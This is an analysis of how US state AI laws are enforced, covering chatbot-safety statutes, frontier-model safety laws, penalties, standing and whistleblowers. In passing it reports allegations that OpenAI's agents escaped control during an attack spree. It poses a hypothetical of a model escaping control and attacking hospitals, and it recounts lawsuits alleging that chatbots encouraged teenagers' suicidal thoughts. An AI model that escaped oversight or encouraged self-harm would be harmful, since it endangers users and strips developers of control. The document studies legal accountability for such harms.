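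California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office.

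California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption, not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other laws. Some of the allegations also seem to fit SB 53 directly. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims, and SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties for false and misleading statements (McGuireWoods, 2025). Attorney General Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they allow broader court orders and do not limit the state to SB 53's $1 million per violation. So far, no public case seems to have been brought primarily under SB 53.

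The suit is nevertheless the best recent evidence for public enforcement. Bonta sued about four months after the attack, while Texas took eleven years to sue over Tag Suggestions. Both he and Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, acted without a private right of action or a new statute.

But this violation was easy to discover. Hugging Face noticed the attack, and according to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. If a developer skips a test that it promised in its safety framework and nothing goes wrong, there will be no victim to report it. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, which suggests that Bonta's office had trouble getting information even after such a public event (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

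Staffing may also become a problem. The complaint lists eight state lawyers under Bonta. The two firms in the Texas case against Meta spent about 42,000 hours on it, which is more than two and a half years of work for eight people. Bonta can assign more staff, but a second case of that size would need them too.

### Penalties and revenue

Frontier-model laws limit penalties to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which is low for the companies they cover. The table shows how long a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, and two larger hypothetical developers, would take to bring in that much revenue.

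| Annual revenue | $1 million, as a share of revenue | Time to earn it | $3 million, as a share of revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 18 hours | 0.6% | 53 hours |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 53 minutes | 0.03% | 2.6 hours |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 11 minutes | 0.006% | 32 minutes |

Under the H/p formula, the right penalty depends on the harm and the chance that a violator pays, so a penalty can be a small share of revenue without being too low. The harms these laws address are catastrophes. Suppose skipping a safety test raises the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The expected harm is then $1 million, and if one violator in ten pays, the penalty should be $10 million. The legislatures set it at $1 million for a first violation.

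Legislators had considered higher sums. New York's bill originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have set penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that used $500 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million.

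The lower limits are probably adequate for duties that anyone can check. If a developer fails to publish its framework or its audit summary, the attorney general will almost certainly find out, and publishing costs much less than $1 million. The limits are much weaker for duties that a developer performs in private. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in revenue could skip a promised test and release a model a week earlier. If the model would raise its revenue by 5 percent, the extra week is worth about $9.6 million. With a one in ten chance of getting caught, even the $3 million penalty costs the developer only $300,000 on average. A developer's reputation, its other legal liability and its own concern about disasters may matter more than the penalty.

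Allowing private suits would not by itself solve the problem of detecting violations, because a private plaintiff is even less likely than the state to learn about a skipped test. The total penalty also depends heavily on what counts as a violation, whoever enforces the law. The $1.4 billion that Meta paid equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations of Texas's biometric law, though Meta had allegedly scanned the faces of millions of Texans. A developer that skips one promised test may have committed a single violation, however many people it has put at risk.

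## Chatbot safety laws that let users sue

The West Coast states' chatbot laws are the closest thing to a test of private suits in AI safety. Private suits should work better here than for most AI rules because the person a chatbot harms is usually its user, and the user or their family can often read the transcripts. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026, and Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 follow in January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) describes these laws' reliance on private suits as a departure from most of that year's chatbot bills, which leave enforcement mainly to attorneys general.

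### What a user has to prove

*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (ETO AGORA, 2025) lets a person who suffers "injury in fact as a result of a violation" sue for an injunction, reasonable lawyers' fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

"Injury in fact" comes from the federal law of standing, where it means a concrete harm that has happened or is about to happen. It can include harms other than lost money, so a user who suffered serious distress should qualify. It is less clear whether a user who merely never saw a required notice would. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that a woman who scanned her fingerprint at a vending machine, without the disclosures BIPA requires, had suffered an injury in fact. A year later, in *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court found no concrete harm to people who had received legally required information in the wrong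 format and could point to no further effect. A missing chatbot notice that changed nothing for the user looks closer to *TransUnion*, but a California court could disagree.

Oregon lets a person sue over an "ascertainable loss of money or property or other injury," as Gluck quotes it. The damages are the same as California's, but in Oregon the judge decides whether to award lawyers' fees. The law relies on private suits alone, so if nobody can show an injury from a company's failure to publish its suicide-prevention protocol, there is no obvious way to enforce that duty. California's SB 243 does not set up public enforcement either, but prosecutors there can use the state's unfair competition law against companies that violate SB 243.

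The attorney general and private plaintiffs can both enforce Washington's law through the state's Consumer Protection Act. A private plaintiff must show an injury to her "business or property." She can recover actual damages and lawyers' fees and get an injunction. A judge may also triple the damages, but the increased award cannot exceed $25,000.

In *Ambach v. French* (2009), the Washington Supreme Court held that the words "business or property" do not cover personal injuries, even if the victim is claiming only what she paid for treatment. Suppose a chatbot persuades a teenager to spend $300 on gifts to keep their relationship going. HB 2225 requires companies to take reasonable measures to prevent this, and he could recover up to $900. If he harmed himself after talking to the same chatbot, he could probably recover nothing under the act, even though HB 2225's crisis protocol is meant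 to prevent that harm. He would have to bring an ordinary injury claim instead.

| | California SB 243 | Oregon SB 1546 | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury required | Injury in fact | Loss of money or property, or other injury | Injury to business or property |
| Damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages, which a judge may triple, with a $25,000 cap |
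| Injunction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Winning plaintiff's legal fees | Yes | If the judge chooses | Yes |
| Public enforcement | Through the unfair competition law | None | Attorney general |

### Counting missed notices

If a companion chatbot failed to tell 100,000 Californians that they were talking to an AI, damages of $1,000 per person would total $100 million. If each person had 30 sessions and every session counted as a separate violation, the total would be $3 billion. Neither California nor Oregon has defined a violation, so their courts may have to decide whether each session counts, as the court in *Cothron* did for fingerprint scans.

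California and Oregon require a notice to adults if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, but they do not specify how often it must appear. A company could argue that one notice at sign-up would have been enough, so omitting it is one violation per user. A plaintiff could reply that each new conversation can mislead her again, so each one without a notice is a separate violation.

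For users the company knows are minors, both states require a reminder at least every three hours, so one user can be entitled to several reminders. But California's requirement applies to "continuing" interactions, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that it is unclear whether a short pause restarts the clock. Suppose a 15-year-old chats for two hours, stops for half an hour to eat, and chats for two more hours. The company owed her a reminder only if the break did not end the interaction, in which case omitting it may have violated the law.

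Violations of the duty to maintain a suicide-prevention protocol are even harder to count. A California company may not let its chatbot engage with users without such a protocol. A company that lacks one might have committed a single violation, one per user, or one per conversation.

The injury requirement reduces all these totals by an amount that depends on what plaintiffs can prove. In the table's hypothetical case, 1,000 of the 100,000 users can show that the missing notice caused them real distress, and 20,000 paid for a subscription.

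| Who can show an injury | One violation per user | 30 violations per user |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 users | $100 million | $3 billion |
| The 20,000 who paid for a subscription | $20 million | $600 million |
| The 1,000 who suffered distress | $1 million | $30 million |

The 1,000 distressed users would also find it hard to sue as a class, since each would have to prove her own distress and its cause. The subscribers are a more serious threat to the company. They could argue that they would have paid less, or nothing, if they had known they were talking to software. That is a financial loss, and the company's billing records would identify every subscriber who suffered it. The company would reply that people who subscribe to an AI companion generally know what it is. That would often be a good answer, but a company facing $600 million might not want to rely on it.

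The texts also leave open whether a user injured in one session can collect for the other 29. She can sue because she suffered an injury "as a result of a violation," and the damages are "per violation." A company would argue that she can recover only for the violations that injured her. That reading better fits the purpose of an injury requirement, because under the other reading she could collect $30,000 for an injury from one session.

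### California's narrower right for children

Under California's SB 1119, the law named after Adam Raine, a child who suffers "actual harm" can obtain actual damages, lawyers' fees and an injunction, but no fixed sum. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress," according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). Gonzalez (2026) notes in *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* that the law does not define that phrase, which leaves courts to decide how demanding it is.

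The right covers only some of the law's duties. A child can sue if the company lacks a crisis protocol, age-appropriate safeguards, parental controls or periodic AI notices. She can also sue if it fails to take reasonable measures against listed harmful outputs, including those that encourage self-harm, simulate romantic interest in a child or discourage her from telling an adult about a problem. Only public prosecutors can enforce the duties to assess risks before release, undergo independent audits and publish a child safety policy. This division makes sense because a child can trace an injury to something a chatbot told her much more easily than to a missing audit.

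The state can seek the largest sums, up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, per affected child. With 100,000 affected children and one violation each, the maximum is $500 million or $1.5 billion, well above the $100 million in the earlier example. Local prosecutors can sue as well as the attorney general, and the office that brings the case keeps the penalties, which gives it some of a private lawyer's financial motives. Because the penalties apply "per affected child for each" violation, lawyers could also argue over whether a missed notice in each session counts separately.

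SB 1119 replaces only part of the older law, SB 243. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, including the three-hour reminder, and puts its own duties in a new chapter of the code. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) lists only one section of SB 243 as amended by the bill, so the $1,000 remedy seems to survive for the remaining duties, such as the AI disclosure and the suicide-prevention protocol. From July 2027, a California teenager harmed by a chatbot with no crisis protocol could therefore have a claim under both laws.

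SB 1119 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of its new duties start on July 1 (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). The text does not appear to keep the old duties in force until then. If it doesn't, California will require fewer protections for children in the first half of 2027 than it did in 2026.

### Few suits under the statute so far

News outlets have not reported any suit that relies on SB 243, eleven months after the law took effect. Some may exist, since complaints in county courts are hard to search and a plaintiff can add a claim under the law to a longer list of claims without anyone reporting it. But there has been no surge of suits like the one over fingerprint time clocks, and no known ruling interprets the law.

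This is weak evidence that the law will not produce nuisance suits. BIPA, too, led to few suits in its early years. Many of the best-known chatbot injuries happened before SB 243 took effect in 2026. A lawyer with a newer case who can plead the same facts as negligence may see little reason to lead with a statute that no court has interpreted.

Plaintiffs are willing to sue. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that private plaintiffs filed five new complaints against OpenAI in one week of October 2026, alongside suits by eight states. The states filed separately but shared counsel and used long identical passages. California, Oregon and Washington were not among them.

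It is also hard to credit SB 243 with changes in the products. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats that November, while several families were suing it. Both changes came before SB 243 took effect, although Governor Newsom had signed it by the time Character.AI acted. The Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators when it announced its ban. The timing suggests that lawsuits influenced both companies, but these were ordinary injury suits, which the families could bring without a chatbot law.

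SB 1119 may lead other companies to follow Character.AI in excluding minors. According to Eichen and Leong, a company that identifies and excludes minors only has to meet the age-check rules and publish a description of how it does so. For a small company, this could be cheaper than building parental controls and paying for audits. People will disagree about whether excluding minors means the law is working, as with the doorbell cameras missing from Illinois.

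### The death cases

The first prominent case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with one of the app's characters. Garcia's claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, and strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn.

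Under strict product liability, Garcia would not have to prove carelessness, but the doctrine traditionally covers physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to ideas, such as the contents of a book. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the other claims proceed.

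That ruling gave other families a legal theory to use, but it came from one trial judge before either side had presented evidence, and no other court has to follow it. The ruling's distinction between a chatbot's design and what the chatbot says is also hard to apply. When a chatbot encourages a boy's suicidal thoughts, the harm comes from its words, but the company's design and training choices produced those words.

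No appeals court reviewed the ruling. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts settlements in five cases against companion platforms. Private settlements give the families money and spare them a trial, but they leave other companies uncertain about the law, as Shutterfly's and TikTok's settlements did in Illinois.

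The parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at age 16, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court that August for product liability, negligence, wrongful death and violating California's unfair competition law. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

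Many others have sued OpenAI since. A Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's suicide (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to try to kill himself (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families in a San Francisco courtroom who do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

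The injuries in these cases are as serious as any, and a judge can examine the transcripts early, so the cases do not fit the usual description of a nuisance suit or a no-injury suit. The hard question is causation, because many people who kill themselves had been struggling before they used a chatbot. Resolving that question is expensive for a company, so even a weak claim could lead to a settlement.

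### What the statutes add to ordinary injury claims

A family that has lost a child gains little from SB 243's fixed sum, because the family's actual damages are far larger. Ordinary injury law already lets the family seek those damages, and punitive damages for especially bad conduct. SB 1119 lets the child sue, or a parent acting on the child's behalf, so parents seeking compensation for their own loss would probably still need a wrongful-death claim.

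The laws add a definite duty. In a negligence case, a family has to persuade a jury that a reasonable company would have had a crisis protocol, but SB 243 already requires one. A family suing under SB 243 also does not have to prove that a chatbot is a product. California courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, so a plaintiff could also use a breach of SB 243 to strengthen an ordinary negligence claim. A company might challenge the statutes under the First Amendment, particularly the parts about what a chatbot may tell a child.

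However, a definite duty can make causation harder to prove. A negligence claim can cover a chatbot's behavior over months, while a claim under SB 243 has to connect the injury to the company's specific failure. If the company never displayed a hotline number, the plaintiff may have to show that the user would have called it. If the company did display one, as OpenAI maintains ChatGPT repeatedly did for Adam Raine, it has met at least that part of the law, whatever else the chatbot said. SB 1119 deals with this better by listing harmful outputs, but it requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent them, which brings back much of the argument about what a careful company would do.

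The rule on lawyers' fees probably matters most for mid-sized injuries. Suppose a chatbot encourages a girl's eating disorder and her parents spend $15,000 on treatment. A lawyer working for a third of the recovery would earn $5,000, which would not pay for one good expert witness. If the lawyer can instead recover $80,000 for her time when she wins, she can afford to take the case. Gonzalez expects fee-shifting to make individual claims more attractive to lawyers even without a fixed sum. Fee-shifting also makes weak claims more attractive, but only if the lawyer expects to win or settle them.

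SB 1119 will also help families get evidence. Once a company knows a child has died or seriously harmed himself because of his conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records in an exportable form for at least three years. It may not delete the child's account during that time. The records could support an ordinary negligence claim as well as a claim under the new law, which expressly leaves other remedies in place.

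Some of the most useful changes for plaintiffs are outside the chatbot laws. Since January 2026, another California law has barred developers and businesses from using the defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. They can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

For someone with a catastrophic injury, then, the right to sue under a chatbot statute mostly supplements claims she already has. It matters more to someone whose loss is real but too small to interest a lawyer. New Jersey's A5607 would go further than any of these laws by imposing strict liability.

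### How the laws passed

Private rights of action have defeated privacy bills, but these chatbot bills passed the legislature with them. Oregon legislators approved SB 1546 by near-unanimous votes, reportedly without hearing any testimony against it. California's SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Few legislators want to vote against a bill about children and suicide, and the bills require an injury, which removes the most common complaint about BIPA.

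Lawyers who advise businesses have objected more to how many products the laws cover. California defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, including "meeting a user's social needs," and Washington's definition is similar. Eichen and Leong think California's will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum says tutoring and coaching tools could be covered too. Oregon's definition is narrower. It covers only chatbots that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue. A company whose product falls outside the definition avoids both the duties and the private suits, so companies have a strong reason to lobby over the wording. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

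OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California ballot measure on children's AI safety, which added to the pressure for a new law. Other child safety and technology groups criticized the measure and wanted the legislature to handle the subject. The sponsors then paused the campaign, and SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill took up the measure's framework, according to a California Assembly analysis.

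Business groups also preferred the legislature, where they could negotiate. In April the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "an important step in the right direction" in *SB 1119 (PADILLA) COMPANION CHATBOTS* (2026), but opposed it unless legislators amended it. According to a different analysis by the California Assembly, the Chamber, TechNet and CCIA had complained that another chatbot bill would interact badly with SB 243's private right of action.

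Legislators changed SB 1119 substantially before passing it. Earlier versions would have let a child seek punitive damages and imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. The final version has neither provision, and it bars private plaintiffs from basing a claim under the unfair competition law on a breach of SB 1119. These changes make OpenAI's support easier to understand, since the company already faced injury suits and the law added a right to sue with no fixed damages. Still, a private right of action survived, unlike in the 2018 bargain over California's privacy law.

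## Who could sue over a frontier-model safety duty

Frontier-model laws mostly govern conduct that outsiders never see, whereas a chatbot's users see what it says to them. A developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents (within 72 hours in New York and Illinois) and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. BIPA's way of defining victims and counting damages would fit these duties badly if a legislature copied it to let individuals enforce them.

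### A skipped test with no accident

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The developer falls behind schedule, skips the test and releases the model. Ten million people use it and nothing goes wrong.

Under BIPA, a company needs a person's consent to take her fingerprint, so each plaintiff has a right of her own. Users have no comparable individual right to have a developer test its model for weapons risks. Any danger from skipping the test would fall on people who never used the model about as much as on those who did. A legislature could still declare every user "aggrieved," but if no disaster happened, the missing test would have slightly raised a user's risk without causing her any loss.

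Damages are a bigger problem. Assume again that skipping the test raises the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The expected harm is then $1 million, or 10 cents for each of ten million users. At BIPA's $1,000 per person, the developer would owe $10 billion, ten thousand times the expected harm. Under the H/p formula, that is the right sanction only if one violator in 10,000 pays. If the law instead awarded $1,000 in total for the skipped test, nobody would sue.

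The number of users is also a poor measure of the danger from a skipped test. That danger depends on what the model can do, and one malicious user may do more harm with it than millions of ordinary users.

| Duty | Could an outsider notice a breach? | Who could show an injury from the breach itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes, by checking the website | Almost nobody |
| Follow the framework | Rarely, unless an employee or auditor reveals it | Nobody, unless an accident follows |
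| Report a serious incident within 72 hours | Only if the incident becomes public | People whom an earlier warning would have protected |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Only with inside information | Customers or investors who paid more because of the statement |

The reporting duty looks more promising for plaintiffs, because most reportable incidents have victims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. But a late report does not cause the injuries that made the incident reportable. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and attacks a hospital, causing a death, then attacks a second hospital on day four. The developer reports the first attack on day five. The second hospital could argue that a report by day three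 would have let it disconnect its systems. But developers report to state officials, who can keep the reports from the public, so the hospital would also have to show that officials would have passed on the warning in time.

The federal Clean Water Act is a closer model than BIPA. It lets citizens sue polluters, and factories must file public reports of their discharges, so a neighbor can often prove a violation from those reports. Penalties go to the U.S. Treasury, so plaintiffs can win only a court order and reimbursement of their lawyers' fees. From 2028, Illinois's audits could provide similar evidence. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the Illinois act's framework and audit rules, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The attorney general will also get the report, so a right to sue would matter most if the attorney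 general learned of a violation and did nothing.

For now, Illinois gives the public a smaller role. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the state. Officials must review the reports that developers submit, but they can ignore those from the public.

### Standing in federal and state courts

Even if a state let users sue over a skipped test, a federal court would probably refuse to award them damages. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins sued a people-search website under the federal credit reporting law for wrongly describing him as a married, well-off man with a graduate degree. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury, meaning one that really exists, even when a statute gives him a right to sue. It gave a wrong zip code as an example of an error that would be unlikely to hurt anyone. But it added that a risk of real harm could sometimes be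 enough, and it sent the case back to the lower court.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) narrowed that opening. The credit bureau TransUnion had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court let 1,853 of them recover damages because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because TransUnion had not sent their alerts to anyone during the period at issue. The Court compared those alerts to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. It said a risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction, but a plaintiff seeking damages must show that the harm occurred or that the risk itself caused her some other harm.

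A user probably could not win damages in federal court over a skipped test that led to no accident, because she would have suffered no concrete harm. She might still ask the court to order the developer to run the test, but she would have to show that the danger to her was substantial and imminent. That is hard to prove about a disaster with a one in a thousand chance of happening, particularly when the missing test was supposed to measure the danger.

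State courts can differ because these limits come from Article III of the Constitution, which defines the power of federal courts. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion*, pointed out that the decision might leave such class actions to state courts. *Rosenbach* shows that a state legislature can let people sue over the violation itself, without showing further harm.

State courts, like federal courts, sometimes require plaintiffs to show that they were harmed. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a California appeals court rejected a job applicant's claim over a defective background-check notice because the defect had not injured him. A legislature that wanted to allow suits over skipped safety tests would need to state clearly that a plaintiff does not have to show harm.

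### When the disaster happens

After a catastrophe, injury is easy to prove, but the damages are so large that the developer may be unable to pay them. Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A company that can lose no more than its assets has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that amount.

Suppose a disaster would cause harm H, the developer has assets A, and a precaution lowers the chance of the disaster by d. The precaution is worth d × H to society, but a developer that considers only its own losses would value it at d × the smaller of H and A.

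A precaution that costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster from two in a thousand to one in a thousand prevents $100 million of expected harm, so the developer should take it. But a developer with $10 billion can lose only $10 billion, so the precaution saves it just $10 million on average, and it will do better by taking the risk. The threat of lawsuits would make the precaution worthwhile only if the developer had more than $20 billion at stake.

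The largest developers are worth much more than that and could probably pay for a disaster near the laws' $1 billion threshold, but a pandemic could cost trillions. A company's stock market value would also collapse after a disaster, so victims could collect far less than its earlier value suggests. Insurance may not cover the rest. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

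Shavell thought safety regulation works better than liability when companies cannot pay for the harm or are likely to escape suit, and worse when companies know more than regulators about the risks. Frontier AI developers understand their models better than any state agency but could not pay for the worst outcomes. Shavell favored combining regulation and liability in cases like this.

A private right of action under the safety statute would do little for victims of a catastrophe if the developer cannot pay the damages. They can already sue for negligence, and a second claim against a bankrupt company would not bring in more money. The threat of suits can deter such a disaster only if the developer has to pay something before it happens.

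In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when a model causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, juries be allowed to add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose one $100 billion disaster is expected for every 100 accidents costing $10 million each, and the developer could pay only $10 billion of the disaster's cost. Dividing the unpaid $90 billion among the 100 accidents would add $900 million in punitive damages to each.

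Weil's approach requires a real accident and plaintiff, so it avoids the standing problem. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensatory damages, and in this example they are 90 times as large.

### How Illinois came to bar private suits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 11, let "only" the attorney general sue for civil penalties. Like California's SB 53, it did not mention private suits of other kinds.

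The engrossed bill, the version the Senate passed, changed "only" to "exclusively" and added section 25(d), which provides that "nothing in this Act shall be construed to establish a private right of action" over violations. The Illinois General Assembly's enrolled text, which both chambers approved, keeps the clause. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* dates the enrolled bill to May 29, so legislators added the clause within 18 days.

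Section 25(d) rules out an implied right to sue. Illinois courts sometimes infer such a right from a statute that does not mention one, if the plaintiff belongs to the group the legislature meant to protect and the law would otherwise provide no adequate remedy. Under the May 11 text, a person hurt by a model could have argued that the attorney general's exclusive authority covered penalties but not damages, though the argument would probably have failed.

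The bill texts give no reason for adding the bar on private suits, and no sponsor seems to have explained it publicly. It could have been part of a compromise, since the other changes suggest bargaining. The engrossed bill delayed the main duties to 2028 and replaced a "detailed assessment" of the developer's steps to comply with a description of whether the developer had "substantially complied." But it also made the law stricter by forbidding a developer and its auditor to have a financial interest in each other.

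Section 30, the savings clause that preserves ordinary claims such as negligence, was in the bill from the May 11 amendment onward and did not change.

### Employees who report dangers

A developer's employees are the people most likely to know that it skipped a safety test. If the developer fires an employee for reporting this, she can prove both injury and damages because she lost her job. Her suit would not directly punish the developer for skipping the test, but the right to sue makes it safer for employees to tell the attorney general.

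California's SB 53 lets a court award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins a retaliation case. She has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have punished her even without the report.

SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who heard about a skipped safety test from a colleague might not qualify and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

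Section 20 of the Illinois act forbids retaliation and uses the same definition, but section 25(d) probably prevents employees from suing under section 20. They can instead sue under the Illinois Whistleblower Act, which allows fired employees to seek reinstatement, back pay and lawyers' fees. Section 20 leaves that act intact, including for people outside the narrow definition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the whistleblower duties start on January 1, 2027, a year before the framework and audit duties. Employees could therefore report a catastrophic danger with some protection during 2027, before Illinois requires developers to follow a framework.

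A Connecticut act that Governor Ned Lamont signed in May 2026 also protects people who report dangers from frontier models. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility Act Brings New Rules for Developers and Businesses* (2026) reports that the act is enforced exclusively through the state's unfair trade practices law. An engineer fired for reporting a danger may therefore need to sue under ordinary employment law.

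Retaliation suits are a limited means of enforcement because they depend on an employee who is willing to risk her career, and she has a case only if the company retaliates. Still, these suits seem to be where a private right of action best fits frontier-model laws, because the plaintiff has information that outsiders lack and a loss that a court can measure.

### Customers and accident victims

Frontier-model laws require developers to publish safety promises, and a false promise can give customers a claim under older consumer laws even if no disaster has occurred. Suppose a million people pay $240 a year for a chatbot, and each would have paid 5 percent less had they known that the developer was skipping the weapons tests it had promised. Each customer overpaid by $12, for a total of $12 million, which is twelve times the maximum penalty for a first violation of SB 315.

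In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory about locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." It held that buyers who would not have bought the locks without the label had lost money, even if the locks worked. Buyers can see a label on a package, but few people read a developer's safety framework before they subscribe, so a short claim in an advertisement would make a stronger case than a promise in a technical document.

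Customers have made some progress with a deception claim about usage limits, a simpler subject than safety. A federal magistrate judge in California narrowed a proposed class action over how Anthropic advertised the limits on its top-tier Claude plans, but found the advertising "plausibly misleading" and let the case continue, according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. Safety claims are harder for subscribers to check because, unlike a usage limit, a missing weapons test is not something they can notice. The best-known deception case about safety marketing so far is a state's suit, described in EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

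Voluntary promises could create similar liability. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026 that asks companies to commission outside safety checks but has no mandatory timeline or sanction. If a company falsely told customers it was commissioning those checks, a customer who relied on the statement might be able to sue even though the accord itself is unenforceable.

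A victim suing for negligence after an accident can also use the developer's broken promise as evidence. She has to show what a careful developer would have done, and she can point to the developer's own framework. The developer can reply that it promised more than reasonable care requires, so breaking the promise does not by itself prove negligence. Illinois courts can also treat a violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence. A developer would probably argue that this allows private parties to enforce the law indirectly despite section 25(d), and the victim would answer that section 30 preserves her negligence claim.

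A plaintiff with the right to sue would still have to prove that the developer's failure to run a safety test caused her injury. If the test had a 60 percent chance of revealing the danger, and the developer would then have delayed the release, skipping the test more likely than not caused the injury. If the chance was 30 percent, she would usually recover nothing, because most courts do not award damages in proportion to the chance. A developer could therefore escape liability for skipping several tests that each had less than a 50 percent chance of catching a danger, even if together they might have caught most dangers. And if a terrorist used the model to build a weapon, the developer would argue that the terrorist's crime, not the developer's carelessness, was the legal cause of the injury.

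### Borrowing a violation in California

California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, may allow private plaintiffs to enforce SB 53 indirectly. A plaintiff can show that a practice is unlawful by "borrowing" a violation of another statute, even one that gives her no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private group sue retailers for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal law on those sales did not provide for private suits.

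Voters narrowed the law in 2004, after complaints that lawyers were suing small businesses over technical violations without a client who had lost anything. A private plaintiff must now show that she lost money or property because of the practice. She can obtain an injunction and the return of money she paid, but not damages or civil penalties.

The legislature can also forbid borrowing, as it did for private plaintiffs in SB 1119, the children's chatbot law. SB 53 has no such provision. Only the attorney general can seek its civil penalties, but private plaintiffs cannot collect penalties under the unfair competition law anyway. They therefore have a reasonable argument that SB 53 allows borrowing. Developers would answer that the legislature chose a single enforcer and that private injunctions would undermine that choice. No court seems to have decided the question.

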